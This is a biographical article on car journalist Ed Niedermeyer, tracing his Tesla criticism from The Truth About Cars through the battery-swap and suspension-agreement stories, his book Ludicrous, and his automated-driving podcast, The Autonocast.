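# Ed Niedermeyer: from The Truth About Cars to critic of Tesla and its self-driving claims

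## From blogger to editor and columnist, 2008 to 2015

Edward Niedermeyer is an American journalist who has written about the car industry since 2008, especially about Tesla, the electric-car company that Elon Musk runs. He has published two critical books on the company, *Ludicrous* (2019) and *Elon Take the Wheel*, which came out on 1 December 2026, and he co-hosts The Autonocast, a podcast on automated vehicles. His work matters to the debate over automated driving because so many people have encountered the technology through Tesla. Interconnects' *Tesla Autopilot's negligence and regulation*, by a researcher in robot learning, calls the company's Autopilot by far the most used self-driving product, but questions whether it is self-driving at all or only an assistant to the driver. Niedermeyer's second book is about the gap between the two. Current Affairs' *Exposing the Fraudulence of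 Elon Musk and Tesla* (2022) said there is "probably no greater expert" than Niedermeyer on Musk's career and Tesla's development, though the title shows that the magazine already agreed with him. In Columbia Journalism Review's *One Company, One Beat*, he said that he had not had the impact he hoped for and that Musk had only become more trusted.

Driver assistance steers, brakes or accelerates while a human watches the road and remains responsible. A driverless system does all the driving, and nobody in the car has to supervise. A robotaxi carries paying passengers this way, though Tesla also uses the word as a brand for its ride service. Autopilot, which Tesla introduced in 2015, is driver assistance. In its first autumn it changed lanes when the driver signalled, but according to Streets.mn's *A Red Tesla* (2015) it did not stop for traffic lights or stop signs, and the driver had to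 put hands back on the wheel from time to time. Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a more capable system that Tesla sells separately. Despite its name, it has also required supervision in customers' cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States and investigates defects. Carmakers report safety defects to it, as Tesla did in its *Defect Information Report* (2009) on bolts in the rear hubs of its first car, the Roadster. The agency also opens its own inquiries. It examined Autopilot after a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016 and closed the case six months later without finding a fault. *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims*, from the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, was openly scornful of that result.

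### The Truth About Cars

Niedermeyer left college in 2008. He told Columbia Journalism Review that the only work he could find was writing blog posts for The Truth About Cars (TTAC) at $25 each. His father, Paul, an industry enthusiast, already wrote for the site and encouraged him to start. Niedermeyer had studied politics. In *Housekeeping* (2012), his farewell to the site, he wrote that he had never been a "car guy" in the traditional sense. He was interested in "the laws, economics, politics and culture of the automobile".

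Robert Farago had founded TTAC in the early 2000s to irritate the car industry. Car journalism depended, and to a degree still depends, on loaned cars, paid trips and advertising from the companies whose cars it reviews, and Farago built an audience by attacking those companies. He did this mainly through "GM Death Watch", a series that forecast the collapse of General Motors and ran to hundreds of instalments before GM entered a government-organised bankruptcy in 2009. The site ran similar series on Ford, which avoided bankruptcy, and on Chrysler, which also went bankrupt.

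In 2015, Niedermeyer and Mark Stevenson, the new managing editor of The Truth About Cars, quarreled over whether this was good journalism. In *Seas, Ships, Old Men and Butter Knives* (2015), Stevenson admired Farago's energy but asked whether reducing complicated issues to quips and potshots was fair to readers. Niedermeyer answered the same day on Daily Kanban, the site he by then ran with Bertel Schmitt, another former TTAC editor. He called oversimplification "a sin every blog is guilty of" and said it mattered more that no other outlet had dared to confront one of the biggest advertisers in the business. He added that his most controversial pieces had caught the attention of editors at major outlets. He was defending the style that had made his career, although GM did go bankrupt.

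He became editor because of a dispute over writers' pay. TTAC's previous owner had cut the editorial budget by 80% in late 2008 and to nothing by March 2009, then sold the site to VerticalScope, a Canadian online media company. Autoblog (2009), relying on an unnamed source, reported that Farago asked the new owner for money to pay the writers, that the offer would not have covered $10 an article, and that he quit with 60 days' notice. VerticalScope then agreed to pay the writers out of his former salary. In *Farago Moving On; Niedermeyer Stepping Up!*, Niedermeyer (2009) announced that the work would continue "under my stewardship". *Farago's Last Post* (2009) followed on 17 November, 60 days after Autoblog's story. Niedermeyer's editorship therefore began in autumn 2009, though some accounts say 2010. By November 2010, Schmitt was managing editor and Niedermeyer's father was a regular writer,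 according to the new masthead in *TTAC Welcomes Murilee Martin* (The Truth About Cars, 2010).

Around the start of 2012 Niedermeyer took a year's leave to work in politics, intending to return, and Schmitt replaced him as editor-in-chief. But after several meetings VerticalScope turned down a proposal he had spent months preparing, and in July 2012 he left the masthead for good, writing that the company's goals and culture were incompatible with his professional development. He had run the site for a little over two years and been on its masthead for almost three. At the time he gave VerticalScope "immense credit" for leaving the site independent, but three years later, in his reply to Stevenson, he called the people there "clueless overlords in Toronto".

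### The Volt and the bailout

His publisher's biography, BenBella Books' *Edward Niedermeyer*, describes him as a leading chronicler and critic of the bailouts of GM and Chrysler. He brought this work to readers beyond the blog with an op-ed on the Chevrolet Volt, which the New York Times ran on 29 July 2010, a few months before the car went on sale. Daily Kanban (2010) has the full text.

GM had shown the Volt in 2007 as a sleek concept car that would go 40 miles on its battery and then make its own electricity with a petrol engine. Niedermeyer granted that GM had kept those two promises, but he complained that the car cost $41,000 before tax breaks, seated four because the battery ran down the middle, needed premium fuel and had less leg room than GM's own $17,000 Chevrolet Cruze. GM had committed to the Volt before its bankruptcy, so he did not accept the theory, popular among opponents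 of the bailout, that Washington had ordered GM to build it. But he pointed out that President Obama's task force had let the project go ahead despite judging the car too expensive to succeed commercially in the short term.

The piece is mainly about price. In 1997, he wrote, Toyota began selling the Prius in Japan for about $17,000, although each one cost $32,000 to build. It absorbed the losses, held the price, and sold the car in huge numbers once oil became expensive. GM instead kept the Volt's price high and offered a lease at $350 a month with a limit of 12,000 miles a year. That is about 33 miles a day, within the battery's range, so a driver who charged every night would hardly ever use the engine that made the car so expensive. The Nissan Leaf had no such engine and cost $8,000 less. Niedermeyer reported that people in the industry suspected GM and the administration had refused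 to sell at a loss so that the company would look profitable before its share offering.

He then added up the public money: the $50 billion bailout, $240 million in Energy Department grants, $150 million for the battery supplier, up to $1.5 billion in buyers' incentives and some part of a $14 billion loan for retooling. This is the op-ed's weakest passage. The $50 billion rescued an entire company, and by his own account the Volt was under way before the rescue, so very little of that sum should be attributed to the car. The Dish's *The Rebirth Of The Electric Car?* (2010) quoted the passage and called the op-ed "the most damning to date".

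GM's communications chief, Selim Bingol, complained to Schmitt that a car cannot be a lemon before anyone has bought it. Outside the Beltway's *The Volt as a brand has become politicized* later offered a more substantial defence, citing industry analysts who said that many cars lose money once development costs are included. Nissan was probably losing money on every Leaf, and Toyota had lost a great deal on the early Prius. The article thus defended GM with the same Prius losses that Niedermeyer had used to criticise it.

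Niedermeyer turned out to be partly right. The Volt never became a mass-market car, and GM stopped making it in 2019 after a second generation. The Treasury sold its last GM shares in December 2013 and lost roughly $10 billion on its investment. But Niedermeyer had also written that GM's future depended on the Volt, and GM recovered without a hit electric car. He later wrote about the company for the Wall Street Journal too, and one of his op-eds there drew public attacks from both Bingol and Bob Lutz, GM's former vice-chairman, according to an index page at The Truth About Cars.

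### Who wrote "Tesla Death Watch"

TTAC began a death watch on Tesla in May 2008. Frank Williams, another writer at the site, wrote the first instalment, *Tesla Death Watch 1* (Williams, 2008), and Farago wrote the eighth, in July. The series is easy to attribute to Niedermeyer because he later became TTAC's editor and Tesla's best-known critic, but the format was Farago's, and Niedermeyer was then a beginner earning $25 a post. He has said that he first wrote about Tesla in his first few months at the site, so he may have contributed to other instalments.

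Williams's post is mostly about delays. Tesla had revised its schedule again and now planned to finish 600 Roadsters of the 2008 model by April 2009. It had also raised the base price from $98,000 to $109,000 for the next year's car. One reader calculated that at three cars in nine weeks, the company would need more than five years to fill its first orders. Another correctly pointed out that the headline's claim of no cars for a year was based on a misreading of the schedule. Farago (2008) was harsher in *Tesla Death Watch 8*. Musk had just promised a luxury saloon, the Model S, followed by a $30,000 electric car by 2012. Farago replied that anyone who knew how long cars take to develop could see that Tesla was "in the business of BS, not car construction". He advised believers to read up on Tucker and Bricklin, two start-up carmakers that had failed.

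The doubts were reasonable in 2008. Fortune (2024) describes how a manufacturing partner in Thailand had tried to build Tesla's delicate battery packs in a largely open-sided building, with workers who had no experience of such electronics. It also reports that both of the company's founding engineers, Martin Eberhard and Marc Tarpenning, had left by January 2008. Niedermeyer remembers a firm on the brink of bankruptcy that nobody took very seriously. Farago was right about the dates, as the Model S arrived in 2012 and the cheaper car was only approaching pilot production in early 2017. But the series was completely wrong about Tesla's survival. CleanTechnica's *Tesla — Dead For 10 Years* (2018) mocked the seventeenth instalment, and by 2026 Tesla was worth $1.3 trillion.

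### Daily Kanban and Bloomberg View

After TTAC, Niedermeyer and Schmitt ran Daily Kanban, a small industry site named after the cards Toyota's factories use to call for parts. It published their commentary and archived pieces they had written elsewhere. A Quartz biography from those years, *Edward Niedermeyer*, lists him as editor of Daily Kanban, a regular contributor to Bloomberg View (Bloomberg's opinion section) and a freelance industry analyst who was working on his first book, about the future of mobility.

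In Lean Blog's *Interview with Edward Niedermeyer on Tesla, Toyota, and the Cultural Lessons* (2019), Niedermeyer said that studying Toyota had shown him why things went wrong at other carmakers. In an organisation that large, he said, culture is "the only thing that can hold it all together". He said this had shaped his view of Tesla. The same idea appears throughout his columns on GM.

In 2014 GM recalled 2.6 million cars over an ignition switch that could slip out of position and stall the engine. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that engineers saw this happen on a test track as early as 2004, when a driver's knee brushed the key fob, and that for 11 years nobody in the company treated it as a safety problem. GM admitted to at least 13 deaths; Jennings and Trautman (2016), in *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability*, put the number at 100 or more.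 Niedermeyer's Bloomberg View column that June, which survives in summary in The Week's *GM's culture of unaccountability*, argued that GM could not both regain the public's trust and limit its legal liability, as it wanted to, and that by withholding its internal findings it had chosen to limit its liability. He also doubted the "professed shock" of its chief executive, Mary Barra, who had calmly described to investigators the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan and nobody intends to carry it out. The charge of secrecy was somewhat overstated, because an outside attorney's 315-page report was public by then, and Barra had dismissed 15 people. But the concern about disclosure was fair. A guest editorial in the Toledo Blade (2014) explained that carmakers must tell NHTSA about safety lawsuits, but that the agency sees the court documents only if it asks, and that its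 rules often keep the details from the public as business information.

His column on Tesla had appeared four months earlier, in February 2014. Musk was planning a battery plant, the Gigafactory, that he said would cut the cost of batteries by 30%, and investors valued Tesla at about $30 billion, half as much as GM or Ford. Commentators said Tesla could upend both the car industry and the power utilities. Niedermeyer wrote that this was true in the sense that "I have the potential to disrupt the world curling rankings". CleanTechnica's *Tesla Is Not A Car, It's A Revolution* (2017) reproduces long extracts from the column. In outline, he argued that Tesla had never made battery cells and so needed its supplier, Panasonic, which had little reason to help lower the price of its own product and had not committed to the plan. If Panasonic did expect a boom in electric cars, Toyota was a better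 partner. The two had worked together since 1996 and were already raising output to 200,000 battery units a year. Toyota had owned a stake in Tesla since 2010 but had not invited it into that arrangement, which suggested that Toyota did not see Tesla as a future disruptor either. Toyota had overturned the industry through kaizen, the patient improvement of manufacturing, and Niedermeyer wrote that Musk was "headed for a stunning fall" if he believed the talk of disruption.

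Each step of that argument was plausible in 2014, but the conclusion was wrong. Three years later, CleanTechnica printed the extracts alongside a rebuttal from a pro-Tesla blog, which reported that Panasonic had expanded its part in the Gigafactory and was hoping for more of Tesla's business. The rebuttal also listed nine announcements of electric-car strategies by rival manufacturers between May 2016 and January 2017. The list doesn't prove that Tesla caused them, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Tesla was incapable of disrupting anything. Niedermeyer had read Panasonic's hesitation as a judgement on Tesla's prospects, but it may only have been caution.

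A later column, from July 2016, has held up better, perhaps because it predicts less. Musk had published a second "master plan" and said that the first was nearly complete. Niedermeyer checked the first plan step by step, much as he had checked GM's promises for the Volt, and InsideEVs' *Bloomberg's Niedermeyer* quotes the results. Tesla had built the Roadster, but the Model S sold for far more than its $50,000 target, the affordable, high-volume car did not exist yet, and the solar-power step depended on a merger that had not yet been approved. He also doubted the new plan's idea that owners would earn money by sending their cars out as driverless taxis. InsideEVs wondered whether he was biased, since he and the company were on bad terms by then, but it did not dispute his assessment of the first plan.

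Niedermeyer brought two habits from covering Detroit: measuring carmakers against Toyota and comparing their finished products with their earlier promises. These habits helped him judge Tesla's prices and deadlines but served him badly in judging whether the company would prosper, since investors were willing to pay for the promise itself. He also kept asking, as he had in his Volt piece, how much public money supported a green car. In 2015 this led him to Tesla's battery-swap programme and to the investigations that became *Ludicrous*.

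## The Tesla investigations and Ludicrous

### Harris Ranch

In May 2015 Niedermeyer drove 13 hours from Portland, Oregon, to Harris Ranch, a cattle ranch and highway stop halfway between Los Angeles and San Francisco, to see whether anyone was using Tesla's battery-swap station. Musk had demonstrated battery swapping in June 2013, when a Model S stopped over a hole in a stage and drove away about 90 seconds later with a full battery. He promised a station by the end of that year, and Tesla opened one, by appointment only, around the start of 2015. Niedermeyer was already doubtful. He had followed Better Place, an Israeli company that leased batteries to drivers and swapped them at its own stations until it went bankrupt in 2013. Swapping suited that business because the drivers didn't own the batteries. He told Current Affairs that a Tesla owner who had looked after a battery would probably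 not want to trade it for one of unknown history.

He stayed for four days over the Memorial Day weekend. In *Tesla is a Fraud with Ed Niedermeyer*, an interview on the podcast The War on Cars, he described long queues at the Superchargers, Tesla's fast chargers, where each car took about 45 minutes. Drivers told him they would gladly pay to swap batteries and leave, but he saw nobody do so. Tesla instead brought in extra chargers and ran them from diesel generators. He filmed this, and the Daily Caller News Foundation quoted the caption of his video, dated 22 May, so his word is not the only evidence for the generators.

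He found his explanation in California's rules on zero-emission vehicles. A carmaker that sells too few of them must buy credits from a company with a surplus or pay $5,000 for each missing credit. Tesla made only electric cars, so it always had credits to sell. As Niedermeyer explained on Daily Kanban, a Model S with the larger battery earned four credits in June 2012 and seven from that October, after the regulator accepted that the car could regain almost all its range within 15 minutes. Only a battery swap was that fast. Through the 2014 model year, Tesla had to demonstrate that a swap was possible but did not have to swap any customer's battery. Niedermeyer concluded that Tesla cared far more about the credits than about offering the service.

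Richards (2015), reporting for Watchdog.org, estimated that Tesla earned at least $295 million, and perhaps nearly half a billion, from the extra credits between 2012 and mid-2014. The regulator's spokesman replied that its staff had seen a working swap at a Tesla facility in 2012, and that this was what the credits were for. Tesla had therefore met the rule as written, but the regulator's staff came to think the rule was bad and said they were changing it "to prevent gaming".

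Niedermeyer's account of the station itself fits poorly with the dates. The California Air Resources Board finalised a stricter rule in May 2014, more than six months before the station opened, according to its *Proposed 2015 Modifications to the Zero Emission Vehicle Regulation* (2015). From then on it gave extra credits only for swaps that had taken place, though a carmaker could count up to 25 swaps of one car towards the rest of its fleet. The board's *Executive Order A-374-0010-2* accordingly left Tesla's cars in a lower class unless the company documented its swaps, so an idle station earned Tesla nothing extra. Yet in a 2022 essay for Slate, which Portside's *Elon Musk and Smell of BS* reprints, Niedermeyer wrote that Tesla got nearly double the credits "thanks to its Potemkin swap station". Tesla had in fact earned those credits through the demonstration. His criticism is strong for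 2012 to 2014, when Tesla collected the money for a service that no customer could use, but much weaker for the station he visited.

His original article was more careful than his later versions. He reported the rule change and admitted that he could not tell how representative his weekend was, because neither Tesla nor the regulator would disclose how many cars qualified. He also thanked a blogger, Alberto Zaragoza Comendador, whose research he had built on. Green Car Reports had asked in March 2015 whether swapping was a real service or a cheap way to earn extra income, and Niedermeyer went to see for himself. By 2026 he was telling Columbia Journalism Review that the credits might have been worth up to a billion dollars, about twice Watchdog's highest figure.

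Tesla replied that customers weren't interested. In June 2015, Musk told shareholders that Tesla had invited about 200 owners to try a swap, that four or five had done so, and that none had come back for another. "People don't care about pack swap," he said (Korosec, 2015, *Tesla’s battery swap program is pretty much dead*). This is believable, since a swap cost money and needed an appointment, while the Superchargers across the street were free. But the owners Niedermeyer met in the queue did care, and several who should have qualified for an invitation had never received one. Teslarati, a site that covers Tesla, later found the station's booking calendar almost full after the company invited more owners, which is evidence against both Musk's claim and Niedermeyer's later description of the station as fake.

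In its *Comments to Proposed Amendments to Section 1962.1* (2014), Tesla had also told the regulator that the stricter rule would not give carmakers enough incentive to build swap networks. So the company itself linked the programme to the credits. It seems to have closed the station about three years after the stage show, according to Teslarati's *Tesla shuts down battery swap program in favor of Superchargers, for now*.

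### A broken suspension and a goodwill agreement

A year after Harris Ranch, Niedermeyer published the story that led Tesla to attack him by name. The story began on 28 April 2016, when a Pennsylvania man wrote on the Tesla Motors Club forum that the front left suspension of his 2013 Model S had failed at about 5 mph on a rough back road. His post, reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla Model S suspension and NDA situation*, says he heard a snap, the hub separated from the upper control arm, and he could no longer steer. The car had covered 73,000 miles and was out of warranty. Tesla's service staff told him a loose bolt in the ball joint had caused wear that was "not normal". The company first refused to pay, then offered to cover half of the $3,100 bill if he signed a goodwill agreement, which it used for some free or discounted repairs outside warranty.

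By signing, he promised to keep confidential the discount, the terms and "the incidents or claims" that had led to it. He also gave up any legal claim over the failure and agreed not to "voluntarily aid" anyone else's case against Tesla based on the same facts. The agreement did not mention NHTSA or make an exception for it. He reported the failure to the agency anyway. In June a defect investigator there emailed him that the joints "were not good" and that the agency wanted more examples to test.

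Niedermeyer published his article on Daily Kanban on 8 June, under a headline in which the real story was "the coverup". He argued that NHTSA relies on owners' complaints to learn of defects that carmakers have not reported, so an agreement that made owners afraid to complain was a "potential assault" on their right to report. He had found two more cases, one involving an owner whose car had lost steering and braking functions, and who got extensive repairs and kept quiet about the terms. In the other, a Model X buyer complained to the Better Business Bureau that Tesla wanted a promise not to report the car's defects to agencies, with a $150,000 penalty for breaking it. That would have been far worse than the goodwill agreement, but Niedermeyer's only evidence for it was the buyer's complaint.

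He also suggested that Tesla might have dodged a recall. In March 2015 the company had sent its workshops a technical service bulletin about loose front ball joints. If this was the same fault, he wrote, Tesla had behaved as GM did with its ignition switches.

NHTSA confirmed that it was looking at the suspension and called the agreement "troublesome". It had learned of the document in May and immediately told Tesla that any language implying that owners should not contact the agency was unacceptable. Niedermeyer's article came later and made the matter public. Mark Rosekind, who ran the agency, said he knew of no other carmaker with such agreements, according to Reuters' *U.S. Reviewing Suspension Complaints in Tesla Model S Cars* (2016). Tesla's shares fell 2.6% that day.

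### "A Grain of Salt"

Tesla replied that night with a blog post called "A Grain of Salt". Electric Cars Report's *Tesla responds to Model S suspension failure allegations* (2016) has the full text, and much of it is a serious defence. Tesla said that it owned all its service centres, so it knew of every part they replaced, and it had seen no other ball joint as rusty as this one. It said NHTSA had made a routine request for information, received it, and identified no safety problem. According to Tesla, the goodwill agreement was meant to stop customers from accepting a free repair and then using it against the company in court. Tesla argued that the agreement could hardly have been meant to silence owners, since the only one who apparently felt silenced had talked to the regulator. The company also said it had recalled seats and seat belts before any customer complained.

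Tesla then called Niedermeyer "the blogger who fabricated this issue" and said he had been counting the days until Tesla's death since 2008. It said it did not know whether he simply had a grudge or whether "he or his associates" stood to gain from a fall in the share price, but it pointed out that short sellers, who profit when a share falls, had bet several billion dollars against the company.

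Tesla had the better case on the defect, at least as things stood in June 2016. Stevenson and Tatarevic (2016), in *Ball Joints Out of Whack at Tesla and Daily Kanban*, noticed that Niedermeyer had the wrong part, because the bulletin was about the lower ball joint and the owner's upper joint had failed. They thought salt and water had probably got in through a damaged rubber cover, which might mean bad manufacturing or just bad roads. NHTSA said that it had found no safety issue "to date". Niedermeyer warned readers that his argument contained "a lot of 'ifs'", but one rusty joint and an unrelated bulletin were not enough evidence for a comparison with GM's ignition switches, which had killed people.

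Musk overstated his side too. He tweeted that NHTSA had found no safety concern and needed no more data, while the agency's spokesman said its examination was still under way. Shepardson (2016), in *Tesla to clarify how customers may disclose problems*, reported that Musk also dismissed 37 of the 40 suspension complaints in NHTSA's files as fraudulent because they gave false locations or vehicle numbers. The agency would not comment on that claim. Some of the complaints were odd, as anonymous people had filed several about salvaged cars, and Niedermeyer himself had warned that many of the early reports seemed to come from one unreliable source. But Tesla had blamed the rust partly on the long dirt road where it said the owner lived, and Musk later admitted to the Wall Street Journal that the owner didn't live on one.

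Niedermeyer was mostly right about the agreement. Stevenson and Tatarevic, who had just rebutted his suspension theory, found the wording ambiguous and thought owners could easily read it as a reason not to contact NHTSA. A lawyer they consulted doubted that any court would enforce it, but an owner who has promised silence in return for $1,550 may not ask a lawyer. Tesla joked about the one owner who talked, but nobody would have heard from the owners who kept quiet. Teslarati's *Tesla clarifies its position on Model S suspension failure* offered a better defence by noting that in some places a court can treat a repair as evidence that the company knew of a defect. This explains why Tesla refused to admit liability, but not why the owner had to keep the incident itself secret.

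The New York Times' *For Tesla Owner, Losing a Wheel Was Just the First Surprise* (2016) reported that, the day after its blog post, Tesla agreed to change the wording "to remove any doubt", and NHTSA said the change resolved the issue. "Coverup" went too far, because a company can fix a badly drafted clause without having meant to hide anything, and nobody showed that Tesla had meant to. "Fabricated" also went too far, because the owner, the document and the regulator's objection were all real.

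Tesla offered no evidence for the insinuation about short selling, and Niedermeyer and Schmitt each published a denial. De Lorenzo (2016), in *Freedom of the Press in the “Die, You Scum!” Age*, quotes Niedermeyer's statement that he had never owned, and did not plan to own, Tesla shares, options or anything else that would gain from swings in the price. Short sellers did seize on the story. Green Car Reports (2016) noted that one of them had posted a link on an investors' site to an album of photographs of broken Tesla suspensions. Tesla was therefore right that some people had a motive to exaggerate its faults, but this isn't evidence about Niedermeyer. In the Slate essay, he went further and said that until then he had not known what short selling was. That is surprising from someone who had written business columns for years, though his denial doesn't depend on it.

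Niedermeyer had been a harsh critic of Tesla for years, but the company dated his campaign from the first "Tesla Death Watch", which Frank Williams wrote.

Tesla's fans took up the accusations and abused both men online. De Lorenzo, a veteran industry commentator firmly on the two men's side, accused Tesla's press staff of fuelling the abuse. Niedermeyer told Columbia Journalism Review that the blog post was the signal to go after him, and that an anonymous source had told him Musk drafted it himself. Nobody else has confirmed that Musk drafted the post.

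In the same interview he wrongly said that Tesla had written the post to attack his battery-swap reporting. The post is about the suspension and the goodwill agreement and never mentions battery swaps. He had described the sequence correctly in Slate four years earlier, so this may be a slip of memory or a result of the magazine's editing for length. The error matters because it makes Tesla seem to have lashed out over the subsidies, when it was answering a story that contained a real mistake. He also told Current Affairs that Tesla never engages with the substance of criticism and gave this post as an example, though most of the post is about the substance.

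### Ludicrous

Harris Ranch had convinced Niedermeyer that there is "never just one cockroach", so he investigated the rest of Tesla. In *Ludicrous*, Niedermeyer (2019) argued that Tesla's reputation had little to do with its performance as a manufacturer. He wrote that other carmakers have thin margins and try to build cars with no defects, while Tesla had rejected that discipline, was missing its own deadlines, and kept everyone's attention on the next product. On the podcast The War on Cars, he called the pattern a treadmill. A company enters a business it doesn't understand and needs more money than it expected. It makes a bigger promise to raise the money, then needs still more to keep that promise. He said Musk did this with ordinary shareholders and customers, whereas start-ups often do it with venture capitalists, who are supposed to understand the risk.

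He gave Current Affairs several examples. Before Tesla went public, he said, Musk told investors and customers that the government had approved a loan of almost half a billion dollars, although the company had not yet submitted a complete application. Insiders told Niedermeyer that they expected to replace the drivetrain of every early Model S within 30,000 miles. The car's large touchscreen, he said, did not meet other manufacturers' durability standards. Niedermeyer said that everything Musk does is "optimized for first impressions". The touchscreen example gained some support in 2021, when NHTSA asked Tesla to recall about 158,000 cars with failing screens, although the cause was a worn-out memory chip and not the display.

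Niedermeyer's best evidence is about the factory. In 2016 Musk announced that Tesla would build a fully automated plant, which he called the "alien dreadnought". According to Niedermeyer, the company's own manufacturing engineers learned of this from Musk's public statements. Tesla built two assembly lines that tried to automate work needing more dexterity than robots had, then gave up and built one in a tent that relied heavily on manual labour. Musk conceded the main point in April 2018, when he tweeted that excessive automation had been a mistake and that he was to blame.

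Niedermeyer conducted more than 100 interviews with former employees for his reporting, but few people would let him use their names, and he dropped many stories that he could not corroborate. In the Wall Street Journal, Gregg Easterbrook objected to the anonymity, writing that "people who aren't identified can't complain about being misquoted". He thought the book was at its best on Musk's attempts to reinvent manufacturing. The objection is fair for claims like those about the drivetrains, where readers have to trust both Niedermeyer and his sources, but it matters much less for the factory, where the results were public.

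Most of the other reviews were positive. In the reviews collected by Book Marks, one critic called the book exceptional, and the Los Angeles Times found it close to the view of Tesla's critics but willing to give Musk the credit he deserved. Forbes called it arguably the best account of the company so far.

The forecasts now look wrong. The publisher's description raised doubts about Tesla's "ultimate survival" and referred to its "ultimate downfall", and in Book Marks' summary Tesla ends up as a "transitional figure" in the history of the car. When the book came out in August 2019, investors valued the company at about $40 billion. The following year it made its first annual profit, $721 million. It would have made a loss that year without the roughly $1.6 billion it received from selling regulatory credits, but in 2022 its profit was $12.6 billion and credits brought in less than $2 billion.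 Deliveries rose from 367,500 cars in 2019 to 1.8 million in 2023, which shows that Tesla can mass-produce cars.

Niedermeyer has conceded part of this. He told Current Affairs in January 2022 that he "got this story wrong" in assuming that things eventually return to a mean that has something to do with reality. He now thought a company could not fail if investors gave it more money every time it stumbled. He also credited Tesla with seeing before anyone else that people in technology wanted a luxury car that reflected their values, though he still thought it was confined to the premium end of the market. Investors' faith explains how Tesla got through its early crises, but not its 2022 profits, which came from people buying cars. By 2023 the Model Y was the best-selling car in the world, which is hard to reconcile with his view that Tesla was confined to the premium market.

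The book looks better on Tesla's share price. Tesla's profit fell to about $3.8 billion in 2025, so a value of $1.3 trillion in 2026 was more than 300 times its annual earnings. Investors who pay that much are paying for what Musk says will come next, not for the current car business, much as Niedermeyer described.

Niedermeyer returned to the subject in two essays in 2022, while Musk was trying to get out of his agreement to buy Twitter. *When Elon Musk Dreams, His Employees Have Nightmares*, published in the New York Times, described a workplace where Musk announced products without consulting the people who would have to build them, and where managers judged his mood by the shade of his wife's blonde hair. Niedermeyer wrote that interviewing employees sometimes felt more like being a therapist than a journalist. He compared Musk with the founders of Theranos and WeWork, two start-ups that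 had collapsed, and granted that the main difference was that Tesla made cars and SpaceX landed rockets. He thought this difference was "starting to lose its meaning", although Tesla was in the middle of its most profitable year up to then.

Niedermeyer's Slate essay, published a few days earlier, was more personal and more hopeful. He wrote that he had spent "seven long and often lonely years" on the story and had nearly given up on persuading anyone by the time the book appeared. He believed the Twitter affair had now shown the public that Musk's judgement could be questioned, and he was sure that Musk's course was unsustainable.

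Four years later he sounded less sure. He told Columbia Journalism Review that he was not in journalism for the money or to live up to some ideal of the profession: "My work is really about impact." He had been early to distrust Musk, and his article had at least put public pressure on Tesla over the goodwill agreement, but this was not the impact he had wanted. He said Musk had become "bigger and more trusted than ever" while deserving that trust less than ever. Niedermeyer said he had found this extremely hard, both personally and professionally.

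## The Autonocast and his work inside the automated-driving world

Tesla treated Niedermeyer as an enemy after 2016, but much of the rest of the automated-driving industry welcomed him. Industry executives came on his podcast, and a coalition that included many companies in the field later hired him as communications director. He learned a great deal about the field this way, and he also gained friends and employers in it, some of whom compete with Tesla.

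### The Autonocast

The Autonocast comes out weekly and covers subjects from robotaxis to electric bikes and delivery drones. A listener's blog post, *The Autonocast*, dates its start to September 2016, three months after Tesla's attack on Niedermeyer. FreightWaves' conference biography, *Ed Niedermeyer*, calls him the founder, but Autonocast's *Damon's Back* describes Damon Lavrinc as a founding co-host. Alex Roy, a writer and long-distance driver, has also been there since the beginning, arguing with Niedermeyer about Tesla. Lavrinc left within a year or so, worked for several mobility companies, and came back for a time in 2020. When Gill Pratt of the Toyota Research Institute was a guest in September 2017, TRI (2017) named only Roy and Niedermeyer as hosts. Kirsten Korosec, who had reported Musk's dismissal of battery swapping two years earlier, first appeared that October, in Autonocast's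 *Kirsten Korosec* (2017), and stayed.

Korosec is the show's reporter. Within a month of joining, she had visited the "Castle", a test site belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, and in Autonocast's *Inside The Waymo Castle* (2017) she told the other two what she had learned. Roy, the enthusiast, owns a Tesla and once crossed the United States on Autopilot in 55 hours, but he also founded the Human Driving Association, which some journalists took for a revolt against robot cars. Niedermeyer is the sceptic, above all about Tesla. His scepticism is a running joke in Autonocast episode summaries, including one in which he thanks Musk "for giving him something to complain about".

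Niedermeyer's scepticism extends beyond Tesla. In April 2020, news stories were implying that self-driving vehicles would save people from Covid-19. In the Autonocast's *The Autonomous PR Dilemma and Auto Industry relationships*, Niedermeyer, Korosec and Lavrinc said these stories didn't hold up under light scrutiny. They saw the stories as part of a broader problem with the industry's publicity and argued that people needed to talk about the technology differently.

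Niedermeyer still spends much of his airtime on Tesla. In June 2025 the company opened a small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with an employee in each car to supervise. Niedermeyer spent a week there, and The Autonocast's hosts discussed the city's robotaxis in an episode released on 16 July. A month later he explained Tesla's defeat in a lawsuit over Autopilot. In 2026 he was still objecting on air to how Tesla was running the Austin service.

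In an episode from around the start of 2026, Niedermeyer heard evidence in Tesla's favor from David Moss, who had crossed the country on Full Self-Driving without once having to intervene. According to the show's summary, Roy was excited and Niedermeyer was less so, "until the end". Roy, the show's Tesla enthusiast, then tried a crossing of his own. Afterward he explained that drivers who report no disengagements, meaning moments when the human takes over, often count interventions in very different ways, which is one of the better reasons to be careful with such claims. His car had also nearly stranded a co-driver at a truck stop in sub-zero cold.

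The hosts' view of Tesla may have softened a little. In spring 2024 the show's summary described the company's bet on automated driving as "clearly not viable". For Autonocast's tenth anniversary in 2026, the hosts invited Reilly Brennan, a venture capitalist they call the show's godfather. They discussed Tesla's "structural advantages" and the idea that self-driving cars for private owners could become a much bigger business than robotaxi fleets, which would suit Tesla well. Brennan may have made these points, but Niedermeyer at least had to answer them.

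### Automotive News, The Drive and PAVE

Niedermeyer worked for Automotive News, the car industry's trade paper, before he joined The Drive, a car website, though some biographies reverse the order. Roush (2018), in *Automotive News hires mobility tech reporter*, announced in August 2018 that Niedermeyer would cover Silicon Valley and mobility technology from Portland while continuing to co-host what the paper called an independent podcast. By 17 January 2019 he was writing for The Drive, where he was senior editor for mobility technology, so he seems to have spent less than half a year at Automotive News. The Portobello Bookshop still lists him as the paper's Silicon Valley reporter.

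He wrote mostly about Tesla at The Drive, at least at first. Nine of the twelve articles The Drive lists under his name between 10 April and 6 May 2019 are about Tesla or Musk. By that autumn he was also writing about helicopter taxis, scooters and California's new law on gig workers.

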